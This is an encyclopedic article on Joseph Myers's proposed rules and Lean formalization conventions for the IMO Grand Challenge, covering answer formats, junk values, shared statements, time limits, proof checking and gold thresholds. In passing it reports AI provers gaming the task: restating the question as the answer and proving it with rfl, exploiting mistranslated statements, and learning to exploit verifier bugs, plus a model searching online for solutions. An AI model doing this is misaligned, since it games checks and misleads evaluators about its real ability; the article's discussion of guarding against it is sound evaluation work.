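# Joseph Myers and the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge

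## The 2019 proposal and Myers's part in it

The IMO Grand Challenge is a proposal to build an artificial intelligence that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world mathematics contest for school students. Daniel Selsam, a researcher then working on the proof language Lean, launched it with several colleagues in September 2019, on a web page with a short list of draft rules. Most practical questions stayed open, such as how to write the problems for a machine and who should check that the wording is fair. Joseph Myers, a British olympiad organiser and Lean contributor who was not on the challenge's committee, did much of the detailed work on these questions.

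### How the olympiad works

Each country may send up to six contestants. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. The participating countries propose problems. The host appoints a Problem Selection Committee, which cuts the proposals down to a confidential shortlist. The Jury, made up of the team leaders and a chair, picks the six problems from that shortlist.

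Each of the six problems is marked in whole points out of 7, so a perfect total is 42. Normally at most half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The total needed for gold therefore depends on how difficult the papers are. It was 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

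Contestants write proofs, which people have to judge. Two officials called coordinators read each script, as do the team's leader and deputy leader, and the two sides then meet to agree a mark, using a mark scheme that the Jury has approved. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and finally to the Jury. In *IMO 2025*, Chen, who was a coordinator that year, recalls a briefing that described the process as collaborative rather than adversarial.

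The mark schemes are not public, and they can be fine-grained. Myers gave an example in a discussion that Han opened in *IMO Grand Challenge* (2020). Some solutions to problem 2 of the 2019 olympiad used the point where two lines meet, and contestants lost marks if they did not deal with the case where the lines are parallel.

### Lean and mathlib

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that the proof follows from Lean's logical rules. Users usually generate parts of the proof with commands called tactics instead of writing out every step. The kernel checks these parts too, so a faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof.

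In a thread he opened in *IMO 2020* (2020), Miroslav Olšák asked how hard it would be to prove in Lean that π is not equal to √2 + √3. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and a member of the challenge's committee, replied with a short proof that the sum is larger. The proof uses the library's result that π is less than 3.141593. One tactic confirms by exact arithmetic that √2 is more than 1.414 and √3 is more than 1.732. Another combines the inequalities to show that √2 + √3 is more than 3.146, and therefore larger than π.

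The library in that example is mathlib, the Lean community's shared collection of definitions and theorems. Volunteers write it and review each other's additions, and an archive alongside it holds formal solutions to olympiad problems. If mathlib lacks a concept, such as the interior of a quadrilateral, somebody has to define it before anyone can state a problem that uses it in Lean. The kernel can check that a proof establishes the Lean statement, but only a person can check that the statement means the same as the English one.

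### The proposed rules

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, posted the link to the proposal in the Lean community's public chat on 7 September 2019, under the title *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019). The IMO Grand Challenge page proposes a "formal-to-formal" (F2F) contest, in which the AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a proof in Lean. A proof earns credit if the Lean kernel can check it within ten minutes, which the page estimates is roughly how long a human judge spends on a human solution. There is no partial credit.

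The AI gets four and a half hours for each set of three problems, as human contestants do, but it may use any amount of computing power in that time. It must be open-source, easy to reproduce and publicly available before the first day of the IMO, and it may not query the internet. It wins the challenge if its score would have earned a human contestant a gold medal.

The list is followed by a note that this is "only a preliminary proposal for the rules", with an invitation to join the discussion. Selsam also wrote on the day of the launch that the rules were "very much up for debate". Even so, people have since treated the list as though it were the regulations of a running competition.

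The debate began within hours, in a thread that Johan Commelin opened in *F2F* (2019). The page originally gave the purpose of the formal format as eliminating the need for human judges. Commelin wondered how human judges could then say why a solution deserved gold, and Patrick Massot warned that the IMO's judges would dislike the phrase. Jason Rute, who follows machine learning for theorem proving closely, suggested thinking of the challenge like computer chess, as a version of the contest for machines, with a proof checker as the natural referee. The page now gives a milder reason, that formal proofs remove ambiguity about the scoring.

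Selsam explained that two aims conflicted. The first was to have everyone agree on the scoring in advance, because Selsam feared that with human judges it would be hard to prevent a controversy after the test. The second was to honour the spirit of the olympiad, which rewards ideas. If a decision procedure (an algorithm that mechanically settles every question of a certain type) won gold with incomprehensible low-level proofs, Selsam would count that as a quirk of the test more than as progress in AI. The ten-minute limit was meant to serve the second aim, since the kernel would take too long to check a proof with too many tiny steps.

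Selsam first imagined a special background library containing only the theorems that contestants may cite without proof and facts too obvious for them to mention. Several Lean users objected that this would take a lot of work for little gain. Floris van Doorn could not think of any result in mathlib that would help with an IMO problem but that contestants were not allowed to use. On 18 September Selsam gave up the idea of blacklisting parts of mathlib and said that any formal proof should count if a computer could check it in a "reasonable" time, a looser limit than the ten minutes still given on the page.

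A larger gap was how to put the problems into Lean. When Rute asked in *How to help?* (2019) what the founders wanted from the community, Selsam asked for discussion of that question, and the thread turned immediately to the dispute over problems in which the contestant must find an answer as well as prove it.

### What Selsam conceded in 2021

No contest followed. In May 2020 Rute asked in *Is this happening in 2020?* (2020) whether there would be formal rules, which version of Lean they would specify and what form the problems would take. Those who replied said only that the challenge was not aimed specifically at that year's olympiad. In September 2020 Quanta Magazine (2020) reported that the team needed mathematicians to write detailed formal proofs of past IMO problems and hoped to extract from these proofs strategies that an AI could search through.

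Selsam gave the fullest restatement of the rules on 24 May 2021, in a thread that Rute opened in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (2021). Rute had decided that the challenge was essentially to find out whether a computer could win IMO gold and what that would take. Selsam agreed, and accepted that two of the 2019 conditions might have to be relaxed. Selsam still thought the open-source rule ideal but said it might not be feasible, for instance if the winning system relied on a neural network that had cost one organisation a billion dollars. The rules would then have to change. Some systems might also be impossible to package for independent testing, so progress on a public leaderboard might have to rest on an honour code.

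The other concession concerned the core of the proposal. If a team won with problems and answers in ordinary language, without using Lean, Selsam was willing to bet that the committee would agree "that the grand challenge has been won". This was one founder's guess about colleagues, and the committee made no such decision. Even so, the guess is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2019 page, under which a natural-language proof is not an entry. Selsam still insisted on new problems, asking readers not to over-claim before they had done well on a new IMO.

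By January 2023 Selsam considered formal proof "the underdog". It needed a lot of human work that few people had a reason to do, whereas language models kept improving as they got larger.

### A committee without meetings

The page listed a committee. When Massot asked in *Team* (2019) what its members would do, Selsam replied that it was for now just a list of people who liked the challenge and would help develop the rules and background tools, though an official organisation might come later. Myers opened the thread *IMO 2021* in July 2021, and Selsam said there that month that there would be no attempt that year because the team was busy with a new version of Lean and with moving mathlib to it.

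In *Current status?* (2020), a thread Lacker opened, Rute wrote on 10 January 2023 that the challenge had always seemed more of an idea than a concrete plan, and that Myers, who was not on the committee, had been trying to get it going. Buzzard, a committee member, replied the next day that as far as he knew the committee was not active, and that he was very interested in Myers's posts on how the technical details should work. In August 2023 he confirmed that the committee had done nothing in years. The only job he had thought of was to summarise Myers's "excellent posts" on the practicalities, and he had half-wondered whether it was better to do less.

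At the end of that month, Yutaka Nagashima wrote to the committee proposing to attempt IMO 2024 with Isabelle/HOL, a rival to Lean, and to translate the problems personally after the contest. Buzzard replied that as far as he was concerned "anything goes right now". Myers, answering less than an hour later, said Nagashima should publish the translation conventions before the IMO and commit to announcing the results even if the system solved nothing. A day later Kim Morrison, another Lean contributor, pointed out that mathematicians were complaining about machine-learning teams' IMO claims but had never set an official standard for a valid claim.

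### Who Myers is

Myers was a member of the British IMO team in 1994 and 1995, according to the *UK IMO Register*, which Myers maintains. Myers has been on the British Mathematical Olympiad Committee since 2010, according to Myers's page *My mathematics*. Myers was a coordinator for problem 6 of the 2014 IMO, where contestants could earn marks for proving a weaker bound than the best possible one. Myers explained in Olšák's thread that the scheme set a range of marks for each range of the constant in the bound, and that flaws in the proof then decided the exact mark. The official shortlist booklet for the 2024 IMO, which the United Kingdom hosted in Bath, lists Myers as chair of the Problem Selection Committee.

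By September 2020 Myers had formalized in Lean a solution to one olympiad problem in each subject area. The geometry solution, for a problem from a contest easier than the IMO, produced about a thousand lines that looked useful for mathlib in general. Myers then formalized problem 2 of IMO 2020, an inequality, in two ways. A program that split the problem into many small numerical cases generated a valid Lean proof of about 9,000 lines, the kind of low-level proof that worried Selsam. A version that followed the official human solution took 40 lines, plus a few general lemmas for mathlib.

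Geometry has remained Myers's main contribution to mathlib because the library has lacked definitions needed to state IMO geometry problems. When the 2020 problems came out, Myers observed in *Geometry* (2020), a thread that Selsam opened, that mathlib could not yet express problem 1 because it had no notion of four points forming a convex quadrilateral. While chairing the 2024 committee, Myers wrote Lean versions of all the shortlisted problems outside geometry. On publishing them, Myers explained in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (Myers, 2025) that too many geometry definitions had still been missing to include the rest.

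### From remarks to proposals

Myers seems to have taken up the rules a year after the launch. On 12 September 2020, in the thread *One olympiad geometry problem formalised* (2020), Myers noted that the challenge still had to settle its conventions for stating geometry problems, and argued that filling the gaps in mathlib was as much a part of the challenge as getting AIs to prove things. Selsam agreed. Five days later, in Selsam's *Geometry* thread, Myers went further, arguing that even a phrase like "odd integer" can be written in Lean in more than one way, and that the challenge should have conventions that fix the standard form.

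The first full list of proposed rules appeared on 24 November 2022 in *Meta IMO result* (2022), a thread Sid opened about Meta's claim to have solved ten IMO problems. Buzzard had pressed Meta's researchers and learned that not all ten had appeared on an IMO paper. Myers responded with five rules, which covered written conventions, independent review of the Lean statements, the scoring of faulty or unstatable problems, and a public declaration by every entrant before the contest. The list opens with "when IMO Grand Challenge rules are established", so Myers evidently did not think the 2019 page had established any. A shorter list, on how to keep entrants honest, followed in January 2023.

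On 6 January 2025, in *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Myers announced a public repository of the conventions, called IMOLean, and described its contents as an initial suggestion. Myers did not know whether anyone was planning a formal contest at a future IMO. In the introduction to the repository, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers calls the conventions personal views with no connection to any project or challenge. The Lean versions of the 2025 problems, which Myers posted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), are labelled "unofficial".

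Individual Lean users have used parts of this work. One formalized a solution to a 2020 problem using Myers's statement of it, and David Renshaw corrected an entry in Compfiles, a public collection of competition problems in Lean, after Myers pointed out two missing conditions. No official body appears to have adopted the proposals. The challenge's committee never issued rules beyond the 2019 draft, and the IMO's regulations do not provide for computer entrants.

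## Stating an olympiad problem in Lean

In a formal-to-formal contest, someone must first write each problem in Lean, and some possible versions are easier than the original or impossible to prove. Myers's IMOLean conventions cover these choices one at a time. The most disputed choice concerns "determine" problems, in which contestants must find an answer and prove it correct. Such problems are common, and all five non-geometry problems at IMO 2025 were of this kind, as Myers noted when he posted Lean versions of them.

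### Why a person has to check the answer

In problem 1 of IMO 2019, contestants had to determine all functions f from the integers to the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b. Selsam tried several ways of stating this in Lean and recorded in a design note, *Determine*, why each one failed.

In the simplest format, the solver returns a set of functions and a proof that the set contains exactly the functions that satisfy the equation. But the solver can return "the set of all functions that satisfy the equation" and complete the proof in one step, without finding out what those functions are. A contestant would have to discover that f is either 0 everywhere or of the form 2x + c.

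Selsam next considered sets with a mechanical test for membership, but no such test exists for whether two functions on the integers are equal. Another idea was to require a list of solutions, finite or infinite. A list cannot hold an answer such as "all real numbers between 0 and 1". In Rute's 2019 thread, Floris van Doorn also found that a solver could cheat by proving only that the solutions can be listed, then using the axiom of choice to define a list without working out what was on it.

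Even an answer in the form of a finite list can leave the problem unsolved. In problem 4 of the same olympiad, contestants had to find all pairs of positive integers (n, k) that satisfy a certain equation. Van Doorn imagined a program that proves only that n and k must be smaller than 10^(10^100), then gives as its answer the list of all pairs below that bound that satisfy the equation. Lean can check such a proof without computing the list. A human judge would reject the answer because it leaves out a finite but impossible amount of work.

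Others suggested restricting the form of the answer. Chris Hughes proposed that real-number answers should use only operations found on a calculator, but Selsam feared that any such rule would be complicated and still too strict, too forgiving or both. The idea came up again in a discussion with David Renshaw, who maintains Compfiles, when Siddhartha Gadgil suggested accepting only written-out numerals for whole-number answers. Renshaw (2023), in *fill in the blank*, gave problem 6 of IMO 1981 as a counterexample. Its answer is a tower of 1984 twos, each the exponent of the one below, minus 3, which is too large to write out in digits.

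Selsam settled on having a person judge whether the answer was reasonable, without needing to read the proof. Selsam expected people to agree in nearly every case. Compfiles has a similar checker that verifies the proof and prints the answer for a person to judge. For problem 2 of IMO 2022, it prints the function 1/x.

### Easy mode and standard mode

The other option, "easy mode", is to put the answer into the statement, so that only the proof is missing. Van Doorn at first favoured this because he thought finding the answer was not the hard part. Massot replied that even problem 1 of 2019, an easy problem, becomes much easier once you have the solutions. Van Doorn then agreed that the answer is a useful hint about which proof approaches might work.

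The argument resumed in August 2023 in Lacker's thread. Olšák, evidently tired of it, asked why they could not start by allowing the answer in the statement, since the proof is the main part of any IMO problem.

Myers accepted easy mode as an exercise but objected to calling the result a solution to an IMO problem. In Sid's 2022 thread, Myers proposed names like "imo_2006_p3_easy_mode" for easy-mode statements. In 2023, Myers told Olšák that anyone claiming an easy-mode solution must make that clear. In the real task, which Myers calls standard mode, the AI must also find the answer. Myers expected a person to check the answer, partly because it can have several reasonable forms.

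Easy-mode statements also tend to lose part of the problem. In Sid's thread, Buzzard described a problem from Meta's results where the original task was to find the smallest N with a certain property. The Lean version was "show N ≥ 19". Meta's system checked that the numbers from 1 to 18 lacked the property, but never had to show that 19 had it.

Something similar happened to problem 5 of IMO 1974 in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that researchers often use to test theorem-proving AI. Contestants had to find every value an expression can take, and the answer is the interval between 1 and 2. The miniF2F version supplied the interval and required only a proof that the values lie inside it. It left out the harder half, proving that every number in the interval occurs. Renshaw wrote a version that requires both.

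### The sample file

Myers illustrates standard mode with a sample file that poses Fermat's Last Theorem as an olympiad problem. The file is jokingly named IMO1637P6, after the year in which Pierre de Fermat is traditionally said to have written the theorem in the margin of a book. The solver has to determine for which natural numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

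The file has two gaps, each marked with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for something missing. One is in the line `def answer : Set ℕ := sorry`, which specifies only that the answer is a set of natural numbers. The other is the proof of the theorem below it, `result`, which states that the set of all n with the required property is equal to `answer`. A solver who filled in {1, 2} as the answer would then have to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

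Alternatively, the solver could copy the description of the set from the theorem into the definition of `answer`. The two sides of the equation would then be identical, and Lean would accept `rfl`, a one-word proof that something equals itself. Under Myers's conventions, a human reviewer would reject this because it only repeats the question. The repetition is easy to see when the right answer is {1, 2}, but Myers expects automatic checks to struggle when a legitimate answer is complicated.

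AI systems do take this shortcut. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, ACL 2026) gives an example from the 2009 IMO shortlist, in which the AI defined the answer as the set described in the question and finished the proof with `rfl`.

When Myers announced the conventions, Eric Wieser, another Lean contributor, suggested a different layout. A statement called `Question` would take a proposed answer as input, and the solver would have to supply an answer and prove `Question` for it. This would let people prove that two Lean versions of a problem are equivalent without first choosing an answer. Myers replied that this works directly only if both versions use the same type of answer. The layout would also put the problem's hypotheses in an unusual place for Lean code. Myers kept the original layout but adopted another of Wieser's suggestions, to import all of mathlib into every file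 instead of only the parts a statement needs.

### How much the answer helps

Liu and colleagues also measured the difference between the two modes. They rewrote two collections in standard mode, following the IMOLean conventions. The first was the 244 test problems of miniF2F, 194 of which they count as having an answer to find. The second was FIMO, a collection of 149 problems from IMO shortlists, 70 of which have an answer to find. Two Lean experts worked on each problem independently. They repaired about 15 errors in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO. The most common error, which Buzzard had complained about, was not requiring the solver to show that a maximum or minimum was attainable.

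They then tested Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model that writes Lean proofs, with 32 attempts per problem. It solved 57 of the 244 problems in the standard-mode version of miniF2F. It solved 201 when a general language model first worked out the answers in ordinary English and filled them in, and 215 in the usual easy-mode version.

For this prover, Massot was right that having the answer helps, although Liu and colleagues attribute the low score of 57 to a lack of training on statements with two gaps. Olšák also had a point, because the proof was clearly the harder part for these models. On FIMO the language model found 43 of the 70 answers, but the combined system proved only three of the 149 problems, none of which had an answer to find. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the problems in training.

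### Number types and junk values

After deciding where to put the answer, the formalizer has to choose a type for each number. "Let n be a positive integer" could mean a natural number with the condition 0 < n, an integer with the same condition, or a member of a special type that contains only positive integers. IMOLean normally uses the natural numbers with a separate condition, because mathlib has more lemmas about them than about the special type.

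Functions need more care. If a problem is about functions on the positive integers but the Lean version uses all natural numbers, each function also has a value at 0. That value is irrelevant to the original problem, but a solver looking for all possible functions would have to deal with it. IMOLean therefore uses the restricted type in this case.

An irrelevant value of this kind is called a junk value. Lean has many of them because it is convenient for a library if every operation gives a result. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. Mathematicians reading the English problem would never think of these values, but a Lean statement can easily depend on them.

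This happened in miniF2F's version of problem 6 of IMO 2001. The problem gives integers a > b > c > d > 0 such that

ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c),

and contestants must prove that ab + cd is not prime. Take a = 21, b = 18, c = 14 and d = 1. Both sides of the equation are 312, so the proof must cover this case. If a, b, c and d are natural numbers in Lean, however, 18 + 1 − 21 is 0 instead of −2. The right-hand side becomes 26 × 14 = 364, and the equation no longer holds. A proof of this Lean statement can therefore ignore a case that a contestant would have to deal with.

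Myers recalls in the conventions that an AI attempted the faulty version of this problem. Meta's researchers appear to describe the same attempt in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). They acknowledge that an error in the Lean statement of an IMO problem made it too easy, and that their system's proof fails once the error is corrected.

Myers's rule is that a solver should never have to prove anything about junk values. If the English problem divides by x in one of its assumptions, the Lean version needs the extra assumption that x is not zero. If the division is in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that x is not zero. The rule allows junk values that are harmless, as in the formula n(n − 1)/2, where n − 1 has a junk value when n is 0 but the result is still correct.

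The same rule applies to geometry. Mentioning the angle XYZ implies that X and Z both differ from Y, and mentioning the line XY implies that X and Y are different points. Myers writes these conditions into the statement. If a triangle first appears in the conclusion, the solver has to prove that its corners do not lie on one line.

### Separate definitions or one long theorem

Some olympiad problems, especially in combinatorics, begin by defining new terms. In ordinary Lean code, each term gets its own definition, which the theorem then uses. The miniF2F style puts everything into a single theorem. For a problem about "surprising" numbers, for example, the formalizer writes a theorem about an arbitrary property called "surprising" and includes the assumption that a number has it exactly when it meets the problem's condition.

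Problem 5 of IMO 2024 is hard to state in Lean. A snail tries to cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns in which 2022 cells hide monsters. Contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. A Lean version has to describe the board, the snail's path, what the snail learns on each attempt and what counts as a strategy. It also has to ensure that a strategy uses only information the snail already has.

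Google DeepMind attempted these problems in 2024 with AlphaProof, an AI that writes proofs in Lean, but did not have a Lean version of problem 5 ready on the day it received the exam paper. Myers, an outsider to the project, blamed the delay on the single-theorem format, arguing that the problem is quite straightforward to state with separate types and definitions. Myers suggested that anyone who has to use the format should first write the problem normally, then convert the definitions into assumptions one by one. Myers also argues for separate definitions more broadly, because mathematicians constantly introduce new ones and a useful AI has to cope with them anyway.

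Myers wants somebody to add any missing standard concepts to mathlib itself, ideally well before the contest. When Myers listed the gaps in geometry, 18 of the 32 geometry problems set at the IMO from 2006 to 2025 needed at least one definition that mathlib did not have. Angle bisectors, arcs of circles and convex polygons came up repeatedly. Leaving out problems that need missing definitions would bias a test towards what mathlib already contains. Myers worried less about missing lemmas, since a capable AI should be able to prove basic facts about a new definition.

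The last step before an AI receives the file is to remove all comments. A formalizer may need them to explain how the Lean version matches the English one, but human contestants get no such help. They may receive the paper in up to three languages, without notes on how the terms correspond. An AI may also have the English text, but in a separate file.

### How errors get through

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the Lean statements in miniF2F with the English ones and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, and 16 problems had been impossible to prove as written.

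To see how much this mattered, they had one AI translate the English problems into Lean and another try to prove the translations. On the original test problems, the best pair scored 77.5% when every verified proof counted, but 49.2% when proofs of greatly simplified problems got no credit. On a corrected edition, the same pair scored 74.2% and 69.7%, which narrowed the gap from 28.3 percentage points to 4.5.

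AI was not a reliable judge of the translations either. An automated judge approved 97.5% of one translator's output on the original test problems, while human reviewers approved 62.7%. Myers recommends that several people compare each statement with the English word by word, in both directions, and use a checklist of common mistakes. Writing a full formal solution is a stronger test, but for many combinatorics and geometry problems it takes a lot of work.

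Sometimes the English text of a problem is in doubt. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) reports that miniF2F's English and Lean versions of problem 2 of IMO 1962 do not match. The English version has an extra square root around the left-hand side of an inequality, which changes the answer. Myers found no evidence that this square root was in the original, and a Hungarian journal from 1962 does not have it. IMOLean therefore follows the English papers that contestants received, and Myers collects scans of the older ones.

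Myers keeps conditions even when they look unnecessary. In problem 1 of IMO 2023, contestants had to find all composite numbers whose divisors have a certain property. Compfiles at one point dropped the word "composite", which made the problem neater. But this added primes to the answer, because they have too few divisors to violate the property. Renshaw restored the condition after Myers asked about the change.

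### One statement for every entrant

Two correct Lean statements of the same problem can differ greatly in how hard they make it for a program to find a proof. Nagashima wanted to translate the IMO 2024 problems personally for this reason. For Myers, it is a reason to have someone other than the entrants do the translation. If each team writes its own Lean version, nobody can tell whether a better score reflects a better AI or a more convenient statement.

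Myers therefore wants one independently written version for all entrants who use Lean, based on conventions published well before the contest. Entrants could use them to prepare training examples, and no team would gain an advantage from final problems that happened to suit its style. Myers also points out that human contestants normally get only one version of the paper in each language. In July 2025 Myers said that teams reporting Lean results without a shared version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

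Mathematicians who use an AI assistant will write their problems in different styles, so an assistant that works only with IMOLean statements would be of little use to them. Myers accepts this as a good argument against training for a single style. The conventions recommend that practical assistants handle a wide range of styles, and perhaps train on them, though each statement must still treat junk values correctly. Myers also saw no conflict between a shared version and the developers' own. Researchers could test an AI on both and measure how much the choice matters.

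Google DeepMind made different choices in formal-imo, its public collection of past IMO problems in Lean. According to Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, the statements include the answers and mark the part a contestant would have had to find. Like miniF2F, the collection turns local definitions into assumptions, and it mixes several ways of representing the plane.

Myers (2025) raised some objections that November in *formal-imo (discussion)*. One was that Problem 3 of IMO 2012, a guessing game in which one player may lie, had only a `sorry` in place of its statement. Wieser, who worked on the collection, replied that the team had decided a correct version was not worth the time. Myers thought writing one would take an hour or two with separate definitions, and that the single-theorem style made it difficult.

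Myers also disagreed with leaving out geometry, preferring to treat competition problems as parts of a single subject. The categories are not that firm. One problem on the 2019 shortlist was classified as geometry for a time before the selectors moved it to combinatorics. Wieser said that the team would correct mistakes and keep the collection up to date with Lean, but that the collection would contain only non-geometry problems for now. The team was unlikely to spend time making the style more consistent, though it would welcome contributions from others.

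## Conditions of entry, time limits and a gold-level score

Even when every entrant has the same Lean problems, a contest's organisers must decide who may enter, when systems must be ready and what score earns gold. Myers's conditions of entry are in the two lists from November 2022 and January 2023.

### Keeping entrants honest

The first list, in Sid's thread about Meta's results, has five rules:

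1. The challenge has detailed conventions for writing formal statements.
2. Independent reviewers check the statements, and all entrants using the same proof language agree on them.
3. If a statement later proves to be a wrong translation, or gives away more than it should, every entrant that used it scores 0 on that problem.
4. If nobody can state a problem in reasonably natural code, using definitions that were in the standard library before that year's IMO, no entrant can score on it.
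5. Entrants declare publicly before the IMO that they are taking part and will publish their results promptly, even if they score nothing.

The rules on conventions, review and faulty statements stop entrants from getting credit for an easier problem than the one contestants faced. A shared text also stops teams from trying several versions of a problem in private until their system makes progress on one. Buzzard pointed out in June 2025, in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), that teams who write their own Lean statements can do this.

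The rule about missing definitions would keep people from improvising a definition during the contest, when there is little time to check it. It also gives entrants a reason to help add missing definitions to mathlib beforehand.

Without a public declaration, teams could try the problems in private and announce only good results. But some teams may prefer not to enter if they have to declare publicly. In August 2023 Rute could not imagine anyone entering without expecting to solve something. Two years later Massot said that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team did not want to compete, because a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this might be a bluff.

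The second list, in Lacker's thread, also requires a public declaration and independently agreed statements, and adds two conditions. The problems must be new, with all coding and training finished before the IMO, so that no system can have learned from a published solution. The marking criteria must be public and as objective as possible, so that outsiders can verify a score. Myers thought no existing claim of AI success on olympiad-like problems met the conditions on training, advance declaration or independent statements.

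According to Rute, some researchers thought earlier exposure to a problem made no difference, while others thought it invalidated every result so far. A new IMO avoids this dispute, but Rute objected that six very hard problems are too few to measure progress. Myers replied that entrants could agree on ten national and regional olympiads that set original problems every year. They could also use the rest of the IMO shortlist when it becomes public a year later, although some of those problems might appear online earlier because countries use them in selection tests.

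Finishing the training early does not help if the system can search the web. Ralph Furman reported in Myers's thread on the 2025 statements that when he tried AI models on that year's problems, the Grok 4 app was looking for the problems and their solutions online. The 2019 rules already banned internet queries.

### Time limits

Under the rules on the 2019 page, the AI has at most four and a half hours per paper and the kernel has at most ten minutes to check each proof. In Commelin's thread, Selsam used Sturm sequences, a method for counting the real roots of a polynomial, to show how the ten-minute limit would restrain low-level proofs. An AI could use the method, but it would have to include formal proofs of every fact behind it, and the kernel would have to check everything in time. Selsam noted that a shorter limit would force entrants to write higher-level proofs.

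Morrison asked whether the ten minutes included compiling mathlib, which would be a "terrible interpretation". Selsam answered that the kernel would check the background library once, separately, and that entrants could then cite its theorems without using up any of the ten minutes. At the time, Selsam still planned a small special library. Under the later plan to allow all of mathlib, a team could add the theory of Sturm sequences to mathlib in advance and spend the ten minutes only on applying it.

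Neither of Myers's lists limits solving time or computing power, and he does not seem to have proposed such a limit elsewhere. In September 2023 Rute raised training data and computing power in one message, and Myers replied only about training data. Yutaka Nagashima then suggested that entrants at least declare the resources they used.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported taking up to three days on some of that year's problems. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), a thread that Wieser opened, Buzzard asked whether that could count as a medal. The 2019 page would rule out such a run because it sets a limit of four and a half hours, but it doesn't cap computing power, so a team can fit far more work into that time by using more machines.

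### Which version of mathlib

Mathlib changes constantly, and in January 2025 Myers explained why it would be hard to choose one version for a contest. An AI trained on a particular version learns its lemma names and how its tactics behave, and may do worse with another. Entrants might therefore want the organisers to fix a version long in advance.

However, an old version of mathlib would lack later additions, including lemmas and tactics useful for olympiad problems. Myers wanted entrants to contribute such improvements to mathlib as they made them. Otherwise, each team might keep its improvements private for competitive advantage and begin every solution with a long series of prewritten lemmas.

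Myers suggested that the rules could promise a recent version and name it shortly before the contest. Entrants would then need systems that can adapt to changes in the library, which any mathematician using them would also want. Siddhartha Gadgil agreed for much the same reason. The 2025 statements also worked with a slightly older release of Lean, and by July 2025 Myers was blunter, writing that any AI that needed an even older release was "failing at practical usability".

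The version also affects which problems count. If the contest uses the April version and someone adds the definition of an angle bisector in May, a problem about angle bisectors may earn no marks for anyone.

### Checking a submitted proof

Lean may accept a file that does not solve the problem, so Myers's conventions require several checks.

The theorem in the submission must be definitionally equal to the original, meaning that the kernel treats the two as the same without further proof. For a "determine" problem, the comparison uses the original statement with the AI's answer filled in. Comparing the text is not enough. Lean finds the meaning of a symbol such as ≤ in background declarations called instances, so a submission could change what the theorem means by adding its own instance. Code that alters how Lean reads the rest of the file could also change its meaning. Myers suggests running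 the submission in an isolated environment, exporting the proof and comparing it with a clean copy of the statement.

The proof may depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. Lean lets users declare new axioms, so a solver could otherwise assume the result it has to prove. The condition also excludes `native_decide`, a tactic that runs a calculation as compiled code and trusts the result without a kernel check. Excluding it makes the ten-minute limit harder to evade, because an AI cannot move a huge calculation outside the kernel.

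Finally, a person checks that the answer does more than repeat the question. The Compfiles documentation proposes its checker, which leaves this step to a person, as a possible grader for the Grand Challenge.

Myers acknowledged in July 2025 that automatic checking was still inconvenient. A month earlier, in Jiang's thread, Myers had warned that during training AIs can discover bugs in the process that verifies their proofs. An AI that had learned to exploit such a bug might submit a false proof without anyone intending to cheat.

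### How many solutions earn gold

A formal proof earns either 0 or 7 points, so an AI needs T/7 complete solutions, rounded up, to reach a gold threshold of T points. The IMO's *Results* page gives a threshold of 29 for 2024 and 35 for 2025. Both require five solutions, although four would have fallen only one point short in 2024.

Without partial credit, an AI would have needed five complete solutions for a gold-level score in 13 of the 20 years from 2006 to 2025. Four would have been enough in 2006, 2010, 2011, 2012, 2015, 2017 and 2021. In 2021 the threshold was 24, so a contestant with three complete solutions could reach gold with three more marks, but an AI without partial credit would have needed a fourth solution.

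The Jury chooses the thresholds after seeing how the scores are distributed. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, Myers (2026) compared the Jury's past decisions with several formulas designed to approximate the prescribed ratio of medals. None of the formulas would have produced more than the 58 golds the Jury awarded in 2024, so none would have lowered the threshold to 28.

The rule about missing definitions makes gold harder to win. If nobody can state one of the IMO problems properly in Lean, the maximum score falls to 35, and in most years the AI must then solve all the other problems to win gold. If there are two such problems, the maximum is 28, which would have been too low for gold in 2024 and 2025.

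Two missing problems would not be unusual, since Myers's list of definitions that mathlib still lacks affects two problems each from 2006, 2007, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018. With that library, a perfect score of 28 points on the remaining four problems would have earned gold in 2006 and 2015, when the thresholds were 28 and 26. It would have missed gold in 2007, 2014 and 2016, when the threshold was 29, and in 2018, when it was 31, and those results would have reflected the gaps in mathlib more than the AI's ability.

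By April 2025 Myers had written statements for five of the six problems in each year from 2020 to 2024. 2021 was the only year in which an AI limited to those five could have missed one and still reached a gold-level score.

### When the agreed statement is wrong

Suppose an entrant solves five problems using the agreed text, but one of the statements turns out to be faulty. Under Myers's rule, the entrant's score drops from 35 to 28, which would have lost it the gold medal in 2024 even though the mistake was someone else's.

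The IMO has been more lenient with human contestants. In 2005 two of them received an inaccurate translation of a problem. According to Myers's analysis of medal boundaries, the Jury set the thresholds without counting these two, then gave them prizes as if they had scored 7 on that problem. The IMO's regulations also allow contestants to submit written questions during the first half hour of each paper, so they can ask about a confusing statement.

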